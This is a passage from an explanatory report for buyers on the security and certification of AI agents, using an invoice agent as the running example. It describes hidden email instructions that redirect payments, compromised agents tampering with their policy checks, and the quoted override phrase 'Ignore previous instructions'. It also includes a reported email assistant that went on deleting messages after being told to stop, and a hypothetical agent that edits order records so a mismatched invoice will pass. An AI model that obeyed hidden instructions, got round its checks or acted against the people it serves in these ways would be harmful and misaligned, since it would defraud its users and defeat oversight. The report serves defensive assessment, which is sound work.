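0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

But the emails that fool a filter tend to be the ones that read like ordinary business, and those may fool the approver too. If she misses 60% of the attacks that have already passed the filter, the combined figure is 6%:

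0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

With 200 attempts a year, that is 12 frauds instead of 2. Testers can measure the 60% by saving the attacks that beat the filter and putting the resulting payments in the approver's queue. Testing her on a fresh random sample would give the misleading 10%.

Controls can also fail together because they depend on the same component. Microsoft's policy engine runs in the same process as the agent, so the two share memory. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes a rival design, argues that a compromised agent could alter the policy, skip the check or call a tool directly. In its design, the rules are in a separate program, and the agent can reach the tools only through that program. Microsoft acknowledges the shared process and recommends running each agent in its own container, a sealed-off environment on the server. A container limits what a compromised agent can reach outside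 it, but the agent can still tamper with the rules if the policy engine is in the same container.

How much this matters depends on the agent. An invoice agent that can only write out tool calls has no obvious way to alter the program that checks them, but an agent that writes and runs code in the same process as that program does. For the second agent, the framework's claimed coverage of tool misuse, privilege abuse and rogue behaviour may all depend on a single barrier that stops the agent's code from altering the checks.

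### Nine categories out of ten

Suppose a firm expects to lose $500,000 a year from its agents if it does nothing. It has assigned each path to one OWASP category so that it counts no loss twice. Goal hijacking accounts for $300,000 and the other nine categories for $200,000. Framework A has controls for those nine but none for goal hijacking. Its supplier can truthfully advertise 90% coverage, although those nine categories account for only 40% of the expected loss.

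Even 40% is too generous, because controls seldom prevent every loss on the paths they cover. The amount a framework saves is:

loss prevented = sum over paths of (expected loss × share of that loss the controls prevent)

If Framework A prevents 80% of the losses in its nine categories, it saves $160,000. Framework B covers only goal hijacking and prevents half of it.

| | Categories covered | Loss covered | Loss prevented |
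|---|---|---|---|
| Framework A | 9 of 10 | $200,000 (40%) | $160,000 (32%) |
| Framework B | 1 of 10 | $300,000 (60%) | $150,000 (30%) |

The two are worth almost the same, even though B would look far worse on a comparison chart that uses ticks. The firm might do best to buy both.

Rough loss estimates are enough for this comparison. If the true figure for goal hijacking could be anything from $100,000 to $600,000, and the other nine categories still total $200,000, then A covers between 67% and 25% of the loss, which is well below 90% even at the high end. For a firm that can't tell which of its paths is the most expensive, finding out is more urgent than choosing a framework.

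In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a British toolkit on AI and data protection, and the European Union's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They identified 136 concerns across the three documents and scored them on severity, exposure to attack, the share left unresolved and the underlying cause. By their count, NIST's framework fails to address 69.23% of the risks, and the British toolkit leaves 80% of the high-risk concerns unresolved.

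Scoring severity is better than counting ticked boxes. But the scores are judgements about texts, and another team might find different concerns in the same pages, so reporting them to two decimal places overstates their precision. A firm that follows a standard doesn't necessarily share its gaps, since a competent engineer may install a payment limit that no document required. The study is most useful as a list of questions to ask a supplier who offers compliance with one of these documents as proof of security.

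### Harm without an attacker

The paths so far begin with a criminal. A firm that lists only such paths will miss harm that starts without one, which has already happened. Cogent's *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* mentions an email assistant that kept deleting messages after someone told it to stop.

The nearest OWASP category is rogue agents, which Tenable summarises as compromised agents that show misalignment or take self-directed actions against their original purpose. Microsoft says its toolkit fully covers this category. The toolkit's monitor tracks each agent's tool calls, failures and attempts to gain privileges, and quarantines an agent that exceeds set limits. This could well catch a single agent that is behaving wildly, but it is less promising against a large group of agents that each do a small part of the work. Siddique describes a further control that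 adds up activity across agents, so that three agents making 40, 35 and 30 calls would together exceed a limit of 100. But the total would miss any agent that nobody had connected to the toolkit.

Cogent, a security company, also describes breaches of three organisations in which the model's safety training was intact. It argues that in all these incidents the control outside the model was absent, switched off or broken, which left only the model's judgement. If that is right, a longer list of threats would not have helped much, and someone needed to check that the controls already on the list were running.

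Less dramatic misbehaviour is probably a bigger concern for most firms. For example, the invoice agent might be told to clear every invoice by Friday and find one that does not match the order book. Because it has permission to edit the order book, it changes the order to match the invoice and then pays. A filter would find no hidden text, and a toolkit that judges actions one at a time would allow both the edit and the payment. The effective control is to remove the agent's permission to edit orders.

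The choice of model could also change how much this path matters. Suppose 400 of the firm's 40,000 invoices a year give the model such an incentive. A model that alters the order in 1% of those cases would alter about 4 orders a year, and one that does so in 20% would alter about 80. A firm that switches models therefore has to estimate its losses again, even if its framework and the criminals targeting it stay the same.

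## Reading a certificate for an AI agent

A buyer who cannot test an agent herself may ask the supplier for a certificate, which could cover the agent, the company that built it, or one department of that company. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover organisations and AIUC-1 certificates cover particular agents, so they provide very different evidence about whether a hidden instruction in an email can trigger a payment.

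### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 contain the requirements that every certified organisation's management system must meet. The right-hand column below applies them to a company that sells an invoice agent.

| Clause | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which parts of the business and which AI systems the management system covers |
| 5. Leadership | Have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
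| 6. Planning | Assess the agent's risks, choose controls, and have a manager accept the risk that remains |
| 7. Support | Provide money, competent staff and proper records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned assessments and controls |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, and hold internal audits and management reviews |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes |

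The standard also has an annex of 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Sigman (2025) in *ISO 42001*. Sigman works for Schellman, an audit firm accredited to certify companies against the standard. The most relevant controls for the invoice agent are probably those on an AI system's life cycle. These include verification and validation, monitoring in operation, and the recording of event logs, according to Singapore's AI Verify Foundation (2024), which compared the standard with its own testing framework.

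A company may leave out a control if it gives its reasons in a document called the statement of applicability. One reason ISO accepts is that the company's own risk assessment found the control unnecessary. The company also sets the criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. Gierl (2026) writes in *ISO 42001*, another article from Schellman, that most controls apply to most organisations in practice and that auditors begin with the statement of applicability. A buyer should also begin with it, to see which controls the company left out and why.

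ISO does not promise that the controls will work, and it warns in a note to the standard's definition of a control that they "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

The company decides what its management system covers, and can limit it to a single division. It must also state its role, which Gierl divides into producing AI models, providing AI products to others, and using AI that someone else built. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate for its personnel department's use of AI while selling an invoice agent that no auditor has considered.

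### The audit, and who checks the auditor

Sigman describes the audit's two stages from the auditor's side. Stage 1 takes a day or two and mainly covers the design of the management system, including its policies and documents. Stage 2 takes one to three weeks, during which auditors interview staff, watch procedures and collect evidence that the company follows them. The company gets its certificate once it has corrected any failures to meet the requirements.

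The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return in the second and third years for shorter surveillance audits that cover only a sample of the annex controls, and they do a full audit in the fourth year. Auditors might therefore examine the company's testing of its invoice agent once and not again for three years.

Anyone can issue a certificate, so accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check the certifiers. Every year, an accreditation body watches the certifier carry out an audit and reviews its methods and the competence of its staff. Sigman complains that one organisation announced it was the first to gain certification before even the final draft of the standard was official. A buyer can avoid this kind of certificate by asking which accreditation body approved the certifier specifically for ISO/IEC 42001.

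Since July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for certifiers on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the length of audits (ISO, 2025). The final draft barred certifiers from giving the companies they certify advice on AI, information security, data protection or risk management (ISO, 2025). It also barred them from running a client's internal audits, even under another name. Auditors could point out a weakness but not recommend a specific fix.

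The rules on audit length may matter more for agents. An annex to the draft bases audit time partly on how many people work on the organisation's AI systems, then adjusts it for other factors. Headcount makes sense as a measure for an office full of developers, but three people can run an agent that pays out millions. Their audit could be short unless the adjustments allow for that.

### What an ISO auditor would see of the invoice flaw

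Suppose a hidden passage in an email, if worded the right way, can make the supplier's agent pay a new account, and the supplier doesn't know this. A competent auditor who reads the supplier's risk assessment and finds no mention of prompt injection should ask why, and that question alone might lead the supplier to find the flaw.

If the assessment does mention it, the auditor can ask for the test plan, the test results and the payment logs, and can ask about the human approver. Gierl says that a written policy on human oversight does not satisfy auditors, who want logs, records of escalated cases and evidence that staff were trained. The auditor may discover that nobody ran the planned tests, or that the approver has never rejected a payment.

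She is unlikely to see the agent pay the wrong account, because neither stage of the audit, as Sigman describes it, includes an attack on the agent. Suppose the supplier ran 200 tests, all using the phrase "Ignore previous instructions", and the agent resisted every one. The records would be complete even though the flaw remained. An auditor who knows the subject might object that the tests were too similar, but another might only confirm that the supplier had carried out its plan.

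The supplier might also have known about the flaw and accepted it. If the designated managers approved the remaining risk, as ISO requires, the auditor could properly recommend certification. But those managers work for the supplier, and the next false payment will come out of the buyer's account. A buyer should therefore ask to see the accepted risks as well as the controls.

The certificate is better evidence of how a supplier will respond to a fraud. A certified supplier should have logs to examine, someone responsible for examining them, and a procedure for removing the cause. These can prevent a second loss. ISO points to separate schemes for certifying the product itself, which can take the management certificate into account.

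### How AIUC-1 tests an agent

AIUC-1 comes closer to what the buyer wants to know, because somebody attacks the agent. The process begins with the supplier deciding which agents to submit. According to Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, companies with several usually start with the riskiest, such as those that act with the least supervision or see the most sensitive data. Four steps follow, and they take most organisations four to eight weeks:

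1. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) compares the supplier's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard, and lists the gaps.
2. AIUC works with the supplier to close them.
3. AIUC attacks the agent, looking for weaknesses that include prompt injection, leaks of data and unsafe tool calls.
4. An outside auditor examines the evidence and judges whether it meets the standard.

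Accounts differ on what the outside auditor checks. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British certifier BSI, describes an audit of operational controls, which covers governance, policies and processes. Sensiba, a firm with provisional approval to audit against AIUC-1, says that an auditor must review the live system's code, settings and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of hostile prompts before it can pass. Both firms sell these audits. A buyer can find out what the auditor checked for a particular agent by reading the audit report.

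The certificate lasts twelve months. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells customer-service agents, it remains valid only if technical tests take place at least every three months. This schedule is much faster than ISO's, and agents change fast enough to need it, but it still leaves gaps. If the supplier switches to a new model the day after a test, an agent that handles 40,000 invoices a year could process about 10,000 on the new model before the next test.

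Published counts of the controls vary. A consultancy's listing on Amazon's AWS marketplace gives 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls, while Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, writes of more than 50 controls in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The two counts may cover different things. Sensiba says that AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so two agents with AIUC-1 certificates may have met different requirements.

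One control deals directly with the invoice flaw. In LatticeFlow AI's reproduction, it calls for qualified third parties to test whether the system withstands hostile inputs and prompt injection. Whether such a test would find this flaw depends on how the testers deliver the attack. Typing thousands of hostile messages into a chat window would tell them little about hidden text in an email. They need to email the agent hidden text while the payment tool is connected, and check where the agent would send the money.

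Some other requirements do not need a test. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* summarises two controls against serious misuse, such as cyber-attacks, as instructions to "implement or document" guardrails. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the safety and society requirements. So even a certificate that involves adversarial testing may partly reflect checklist compliance.

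### The dispute over AIUC's incentives

Zeltser's first two criticisms are about choices the supplier makes. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one, which agent to submit, and which of its tools and data flows to include. A supplier with a safe agent that answers questions and a riskier one that moves money can submit the first and put the badge on its home page. The supplier also picks the auditor. Audit firms want repeat business, and an auditor known to be strict may get less of it.

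ISO certification has the same weakness, because companies also choose their ISO certifiers. But an ISO certifier has to satisfy an accreditation body that neither wrote the standard nor sells the certificate, whereas AIUC itself approves the auditors for AIUC-1.

Zeltser's most serious criticism is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, and sells insurance for agents that have passed. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. He points as a precedent to credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The second step of the process adds to the worry because AIUC tests an agent after helping to repair it. The draft rules would bar an ISO certifier from advising a client in this way.

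AIUC's founders reply that the insurance makes them careful. If AIUC certifies a weak agent and then insures it, it pays for the resulting losses. The argument has some merit, since the nuclear insurers whose accident estimate proved better than the government's also had their own money at stake.

The strength of the reply depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. Suppose, with invented figures, that AIUC earns $30,000 from certifying an agent, and that certifying it despite a known weakness adds $100,000 to the policy's expected losses.

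| Who bears the extra loss | Cost to AIUC | AIUC's net result from passing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC insures the agent and bears all of it | $100,000 | −$70,000 |
| AIUC insures the agent, but other insurers bear 80% | $20,000 | +$10,000 |
| The supplier buys no insurance from AIUC | $0 | +$30,000 |

The table leaves out the damage to AIUC's reputation, which might well outweigh a single fee. It also leaves out the premium. An insurer that knows an agent is weak can charge more for the policy and still issue the certificate. It has then judged the risk accurately, but the buyer doesn't find out. The buyer could ask the supplier whether it took out the insurance, what losses the policy covers, and whether AIUC raised the price or excluded anything. She would learn a good deal about an invoice agent if its policy excluded fraudulent payments.

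None of this shows that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed. The scheme is new, and Zeltser expects its value to become clear over several rounds of certification. For now, he advises buyers to treat the audit report as useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls, which seems fair.

### Where SOC 2 fits

Many suppliers will offer a SOC 2 report instead. In a SOC 2 attestation, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, under a scheme governed by the American accountants' institute, the AICPA. The examination can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. American buyers of online software often ask for such a report, and it can be good evidence on matters such as who can log in to the supplier's servers. But Sigman notes that SOC 2 has no specific requirements for governing AI, although a supplier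 can choose to add AI controls to the examination. A supplier could therefore have a clean SOC 2 report and an agent that follows instructions hidden in an email.

### Matching a certificate to the agent in use

Reading any certificate starts with comparing its scope to the system the buyer will run. The invented example below does this for an invoice agent with an AIUC-1 certificate.

| | What the testers examined | What the buyer will run on 1 September |
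|---|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice assistant, version 3 | Invoice assistant, version 3 |
| Model | The supplier's January model | A newer model, installed in June |
| Tools | Read email, look up orders, draft payments | The same, and send payments |
| Material it reads | Text of emails | Text of emails, and attachments |
| Dates | Audit in February, last retest on 12 May | A one-year contract |

The name and version of the agent match, but its tools differ, and the tools matter most. The tested agent could only draft payments, which a person then had to send, while the buyer's agent can send money by itself. Every successful attack in the test would have produced a bad draft, but the same attack in September could produce a loss.

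The May test can't show whether the model installed in June is better or worse at resisting hidden instructions. Nobody has tested the attachments. The next retest was due by 12 August, so the certificate may also have lapsed. The buyer can ask the supplier to repeat the test on her configuration, or remove the agent's permission to send payments until the supplier does.

The buyer should check that the scope of an ISO certificate names the division that makes the agent and covers the company as a provider of AI products, not just as a user of them. If it does, she can ask how the supplier decides when a change of model requires new tests. A supplier with a working management system should already have an answer.

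She should then look for what the certificate leaves out. For ISO/IEC 42001, the statement of applicability lists the controls the supplier excluded and why. ISO says the necessary controls should be available to interested parties "as appropriate", so she has grounds to ask but may not get an answer. For AIUC-1, she needs the list of attacks that succeeded, including those in the first round. An early failure need not count against the supplier. If the testers got a false payment through and the supplier responded with a fixed rule against paying unknown accounts, the agent is safer. If the supplier only taught a filter to recognise the testers' wording, she should ask whether the retest used new wording.

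Zeltser recommends asking for evidence from the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. The buyer should get the retest's results as well as its date, and find out what result would have counted as a failure. A supplier that will not publish this information may share it under a confidentiality agreement.

Finally, she can ask who paid for the work and who had the power to refuse the certificate. The supplier usually pays, so payment alone is no reason to dismiss the result. It is more worrying if nobody could have refused the certificate without losing money. She can also ask how many agents the auditor or tester has turned down, or passed only after a major repair. If the answer is none out of fifty, it is more likely that the test is easy or that weak applicants get help until they pass than that all fifty were excellent.

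### How much suppliers disclose

Buyers have to ask because suppliers publish little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents of 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. It found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. It could document third-party testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex.

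Certificates and similar assurances were far more common, and only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard. The software company HubSpot, for example, lists compliance with SOC 2 and other schemes for its Breeze agents, and reports that an outside firm carried out a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system. But Staufer and colleagues found neither the test's method nor its results, so a buyer could learn from these documents that some testing had been done, but little beyond what she would already have assumed.

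The index measures what companies publish, and some may have tested thoroughly but kept the results private. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index also excludes specialised products, such as agents that only handle invoices. Sellers of such agents may be more open, though small suppliers probably don't publish much more than large ones.

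## How security certification has failed before

When a supplier publishes no test results, a buyer must rely mostly on the certifier's judgement. Certifiers assessed computer security long before AI agents existed, and some of their failures are well documented. In September 2013, auditors certified that the American retailer Target met PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard. Attackers broke in that November and took the details of 40 million cards.

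From those two facts, a buyer cannot tell whether the certificate failed because the standard left something out or because the auditors missed a fault that it covered. The buyer needs to know, because a stricter auditor will not help if the gap is in the standard.

### What perfect compliance leaves open

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for gaps in three American standards: PCI DSS, the tax authority's rules for protecting tax records, and a standard for the computers that run the electric grid. They asked what could still go wrong at an organisation that did exactly what each standard required and nothing more. Six researchers read the tax rules separately, and smaller groups then read the other two standards. They dropped any issue they could not all agree on, which left 148 issues.

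Reading a standard this literally seems fair because all four compliance experts the researchers consulted had seen auditors use the documents line by line, even though the people who write standards often say they are not checklists.

The researchers sorted the issues by four root causes. The right-hand column gives invented examples of how each cause could appear in a standard for agents.

| Root cause | What it means | An invented rule for an invoice agent |
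|---|---|---|
| Data vulnerability | Following the rule exposes sensitive data | "Keep a full copy of every prompt." The copies contain suppliers' bank details |
| Unenforceable control | Nobody can enforce the rule as written | "The agent shall never act on a malicious instruction" |
| Under-defined process | The rule leaves out steps that security depends on | "Suspend the agent after an incident." Nobody has the job of doing it |
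| Ambiguous specification | Readers can reasonably disagree about the meaning | "Retest after significant changes." One supplier counts a new model as significant and another does not |

The four experts, who included a co-author of the grid standard, judged 49 of the 148 issues. They confirmed 36 (73%) in their own environments, called 10 plausible elsewhere and rejected three. The researchers had given priority to the riskiest issues, so the 73% can't be assumed to hold for all 148. Some confirmed issues may also never lead to a break-in. But the experts worked in compliance and had some reason to defend the standards, which makes their agreement more persuasive.

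Stevens and colleagues also tried to report their findings, but there was no clear process for reporting a fault in a standard. By the time they published, their work had led to one change in PCI DSS. AIUC-1 is updated quarterly, so its faults could be fixed much faster if outsiders have a way to report them.

A buyer can do a small version of this audit in an afternoon. For each requirement that bears on false payments, she imagines a supplier that does the least work needed to meet it, and asks whether that supplier's agent would pay an invoice that contains a hidden instruction. For example, a supplier could meet a rule that calls for "testing against prompt injection" by testing only the chat window.

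### Faults that assessors miss

A thorough standard achieves little if assessors do not notice when a company breaks it. It is hard to measure how many faults assessors miss at a real company, because nobody has a full list to compare with their findings. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) built an online shop with 35 planted faults, each of which they could switch on or off. They then ordered security scans from six companies, as an ordinary shop would.

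Most online shops depend on scans like these. A merchant with fewer than a million card transactions a year generally has to pass a quarterly remote scan and fill in a questionnaire about itself, but does not need an auditor to visit. A remote scan cannot detect six of the 35 planted faults, such as storing passwords unencrypted. Of the 29 it could detect, a merchant must fix 26 to get a certificate under the industry's rules.

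The experiment ran as follows for each scanning company:

1. Switch on every fault and order a scan.
2. Record which faults the scanner reports.
3. Fix only the faults that the scanner insists on.
4. Scan again until the shop gets its certificate.
5. Record which faults the certified shop still has.

The paper does not name the companies, because some of their contracts forbid customers to publish test results.

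| Scanner | Price | Approved by the card industry | Faults detected, out of 29 | Faults fixed to get the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 21 |
| 1 and 4, which share scanning equipment | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 10 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 13 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 3 |

All six scanners certified a shop that still had major faults. Five of them broke the industry's scanning rules according to the paper's detailed results, but none fully complied according to its abstract.

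The last two columns show whether a scanner missed a fault or detected it and certified the shop anyway. Every scanner detected that the shop's database was open to the internet. The scanning rules treat that as an automatic failure, yet only Scanners 2 and 5 required a fix. No scanner detected that the shop sent login details unencrypted.

None of the six scanners found either of the two planted login forms that would run an attacker's database commands. Programmers have known for many years how to prevent this older attack, which David C compared with prompt injection. Each scanner sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. If automated tools can miss a well-understood fault after that many requests, a buyer should not assume that thousands of automated prompts will find a poorly understood one.

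Rahaman and colleagues then checked 1,203 real shopping sites with a tool that tested for 17 of the faults without disrupting the sites. They found that 86% had at least one fault that should have disqualified them from certification. They could not see the certificates, and assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan because banks require one, though some banks may not have checked.

The 86% also includes sites with faults of very different severity. The most common disqualifying fault, on 63% of sites, was loading external scripts without checking whether they had been altered, which an attacker can exploit only with some effort. The researchers rated nine of the 17 faults as highly severe. The site counts for those nine add up to 334, so at most 28% of the sites had a highly severe fault, and fewer if some had more than one.

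### Planting faults for agent certifiers

The same design would work on the companies that certify agents. An experimenter builds an invoice agent with faults that she can switch on and off, submits it for certification, fixes only what the certifier demands, and records what is left. Some of the faults could be these:

| Planted fault | What an assessor has to do to find it |
|---|---|
| Hidden text in an attachment can change the account number | Send attachments and check where the money would go |
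| A second payment tool ignores the payment limit | Try a payment over the limit through every tool |
| The developer forgot to load the policy file | Tell the agent to do something the policy forbids |
| The approver sees only the agent's summary | Sit beside her while she approves a payment |
| The agent can edit the order book | Compare its permissions with its job |

Agents complicate the design because a language model does not behave the same way every time. If the model follows the hidden text in 20% of attempts, an assessor who tries five times has a 33% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.8⁵), so missing the fault may be bad luck rather than carelessness. The experimenter therefore has to measure how often each fault appears before submitting the agent. She should also plant some faults in ordinary code, where they appear every time, and submit a clean version to check for false alarms.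 Scanner 2 raised a false alarm when it mistook the shop's currency menu for a security hole, and the researchers had to rewrite working code to get their certificate.

Planted faults can also give a rough idea of how many genuine ones an assessor has missed. Suppose the agent has 20 planted faults, and the testers find 12 of them along with 6 faults that nobody planted. If genuine faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the testers found about 60% of both:

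genuine faults ≈ 6 ÷ 0.60 = 10, so about 4 remain

This estimate is loose because, with 20 planted faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would leave about one to eleven genuine faults undetected. The genuine faults are probably also harder to find than those an experimenter thought of planting.

Deceiving a certifier of agents would take more effort than deceiving a scanner. A scan is automatic and costs as little as $59, but AIUC-1 certification takes weeks and involves people who read policies and talk to staff. A group of buyers, an insurer or an accreditation body could more easily run a similar experiment with a real supplier, which would plant the faults in a test copy of its agent. They would have to keep changing the faults. The card industry already makes scanning companies pass a trial on a test system before it approves them, and the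 approved scanners in the original experiment had presumably passed it.

Until someone does this, a buyer can ask a certifier what share of planted faults its assessors find. The buyer can also ask a supplier to switch off one control in a test copy before the next quarterly retest, then see whether the testers' report mentions it. The certifier's management would need to agree to this beforehand and not tell the testers.

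### The Delve affair

All this assumes that somebody examined the system. Delve, an American start-up, sells software that helps companies get SOC 2 reports and other security credentials. A former customer, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver, alleges that much of the evidence behind those credentials was invented. DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) analyses hundreds of audit reports that had leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet.

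The leak contained 494 SOC 2 report files. According to DeepDelver, a stock sentence about security software appears in 493 of them. Some reports contained the auditor's tests and favourable conclusions before the customer had described its own systems. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote these conclusions from a template and that audit firms signed them. DeepDelver also says that Delve's software gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place.

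Delve denies the accusations. Its founders called them a "coordinated smear campaign" in a video of 3 April, quoted in The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), and said they were based on fabricated claims, selected screenshots and data taken out of context. Infinity Compliance quotes a company blog post saying that Delve has "never signed an audit report" and that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final certifications. Delve describes its templates as starting points. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that the company has also offered customers free repeat audits and said it would drop audit firms that fall below its standards. The article quotes the chief executive's admission that "we grew too fast and fell short of our own standard".

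Some of the dispute turns on a calculation that anyone can check. Of the leaked files, 259 are Type II reports, in which the auditor tests whether controls worked over a period, here about three months. All 259 say that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because none had occurred. Suppose each report covers a different firm, and each firm had a 5% chance of an incident in its three months, independently of the others. The chance that all 259 had none is:

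0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0000017, or about 2 in a million

The answer depends heavily on the 5%, which is a guess. Many of the customers were young companies, and a small firm may go years without noticing and recording an incident. If each firm had a 1% chance of recording one, the probability that all 259 had none rises to about 7%, which would not be suspicious. The leak also includes duplicates and test documents, so there may be far fewer than 259 firms. With 150 firms and a 5% chance each, the probability is about 1 in 2,200.

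All 259 reports also say that the firm made no significant changes to its people or their roles during the period and lost no customers. These claims are harder to explain, because staff changes and lost customers are ordinary events in a start-up. If only 150 firms each had a 10% chance of losing a customer in three months, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 7 million. The sentence on incidents also lacks the same word in every report ("because there no security incidents reported"), so people or software must have copied it, whatever the true incident rate.

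Copying alone does not prove fraud. If the leaked files were drafts, as Delve says, the sentence could have been a placeholder for an auditor to correct later. The question is then whether the auditors corrected it. DeepDelver compares drafts with the final reports that some customers published, and finds no difference except the auditor's signature. This comparison, if accurate, is the strongest part of the accusation. Delve's customers can check it against their own copies.

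The accusations reached a federal court in Texas in April 2026. ComplianceHub.wiki describes a proposed class action against Delve, Mercor (a recruiting company) and the maker of LiteLLM, a software library that programs use to call language models. LiteLLM's maker had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials through Delve, and the complaint alleges that they were based on fabricated evidence. On 27 March, attackers used stolen credentials to publish two poisoned versions of the library, which stayed online for about 40 minutes. Mercor was among thousands of companies affected. At the time of ComplianceHub.wiki's account, the allegations had not been proven in court.

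The complaint cites at least 494 fabricated reports. DeepDelver counted the same number of SOC 2 files in the leak, including test documents with company names such as "sdf", so the complaint's figure is probably not independent confirmation. It is also unclear whether an honest audit would have kept the attackers from stealing the credentials they used.

To guard against invented evidence, a buyer should ask for something tedious to fake and easy to check. For an invoice agent, that could be the full record of twenty attacks, with the times, the text of each email and the payment order the agent wrote. She can check that the record includes the names of the agent's real tools and compare the times with the supplier's own logs. She can contact the auditor directly and ask to see a report on another client, with the names removed. If both reports contain the same findings in the same words,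 she should ask why.

### Flaws in certified products

Even an honest, expensive examination can miss a serious flaw. Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying security products such as smartcards. The manufacturer states what its product is supposed to protect, usually by picking a template for that type of product, and an independent laboratory checks whether the product protects it. This can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Higher assurance levels involve closer scrutiny.

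In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) built software that collects the scheme's public documents and matches certified products to known flaws by comparing their names and versions with those in a US government vulnerability database. It covered 1,631 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones. The researchers checked samples by hand and tuned the matching until nearly 90% of the matches were correct.

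One of their examples is ROCA, a flaw in how some certified chips made encryption keys. It affected products with high assurance levels. A common type of key pair starts with two large secret prime numbers. The public key contains their product, and the private key stays safe as long as nobody can work out the primes. A software library on Infineon chips generated the primes with a shortcut that gave them a pattern, which left an attacker with far fewer possibilities to search. For some common key lengths, an attacker with enough computing power could work out the private key from the public key alone.

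A certificate can be accurate and still mislead people about how safe a product is. Janovsky and colleagues cite a study by Shapiro of a version of Windows that held a Common Criteria certificate. The evaluation had assumed well-managed users with no hostile intent, an assumption that doesn't hold on the internet. An equivalent certificate for an invoice agent might assume that every email comes from a genuine supplier. The agent could then meet all the certificate's requirements and still pay a fake invoice emailed by a criminal.

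When researchers find a flaw in a certified component, someone has to work out which other products contain it. A certified smartcard may use a certified chip, which may use a certified library, and certification documents record these links in ordinary text. Janovsky and colleagues wrote their software partly to trace these links. Their analysis of flaws covers only Common Criteria, but the software also collects documents from FIPS 140, a North American scheme for certifying encryption products. They cite an earlier study in which Cohney and colleagues read FIPS 140 documents by hand and found certified products with badly flawed random-number generators. Outsiders could do this because the scheme publishes the documents.

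Agents share components too. If forty certified agents use the same filter and someone finds a sentence that gets past it, all forty may become vulnerable at once, and their certificates won't show it. A buyer should therefore ask which components her agent depends on, who will tell her when one turns out to be faulty, and whether the repaired version will still be certified. A Common Criteria certificate covers a fixed configuration, so a customer may have to choose between the faulty certified version and the repaired one until the repair is certified.

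The scheme still has some value despite these flaws. Janovsky and colleagues also found that some of its requirements are associated with fewer and less severe known flaws. Researchers probably also examine smartcards more closely than most products because so much depends on them, which would lead to more of their flaws being found and recorded in databases.

### Who benefits from a lenient certifier

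Murdoch, Bond and Anderson argued in 2012 that certification schemes fail partly because those involved have reasons to be lenient. As with ISO and AIUC-1 certificates, the supplier usually picks the assessor. The buyer has no say, but would lose money if the product failed. Murdoch and colleagues also criticised the lack of transparency in Common Criteria and FIPS 140, and Janovsky and colleagues say the problem persists.

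Nobody has to be corrupt for this to lower standards. Suppose an invoice agent has a serious flaw, and each of several honest certifiers has a 30% chance of missing it. A supplier that goes to one of them has a 30% chance of getting a certificate. If it can try three, and their chances of missing the flaw are independent, the figure rises to 66%:

1 − 0.70³ = 0.657

The buyer sees the certificate from the third and never hears about the other two.

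A supplier could avoid a lot of work by shopping around for a lenient certifier. In the card-scanning experiment, the same shop needed 21 repairs to satisfy the strictest scanner and 3 to satisfy the most lenient, and it could put either certificate on its website. Lenient certification can also be cheap. DeepDelver reports that Delve cut its price for SOC 2 from $15,000 to $6,000 during the negotiation, while adding ISO 27001 and a penetration test. It also reports that Delve's staff reassured customers by saying no client had ever failed an audit, which should worry buyers who rely on the certificates.

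Certifiers also have reasons to be strict. A certifier that passes too many bad products may lose its accreditation or reputation, and one that sells insurance, as AIUC does, may have to pay for some of the losses. But these penalties usually come long after the certifier has collected its fee, and only if someone traces the loss to the certificate. A buyer can ask which other certifiers the supplier approached and what they found. A large buyer can also choose the assessor, even if the supplier still pays.

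### What a certified victim proves

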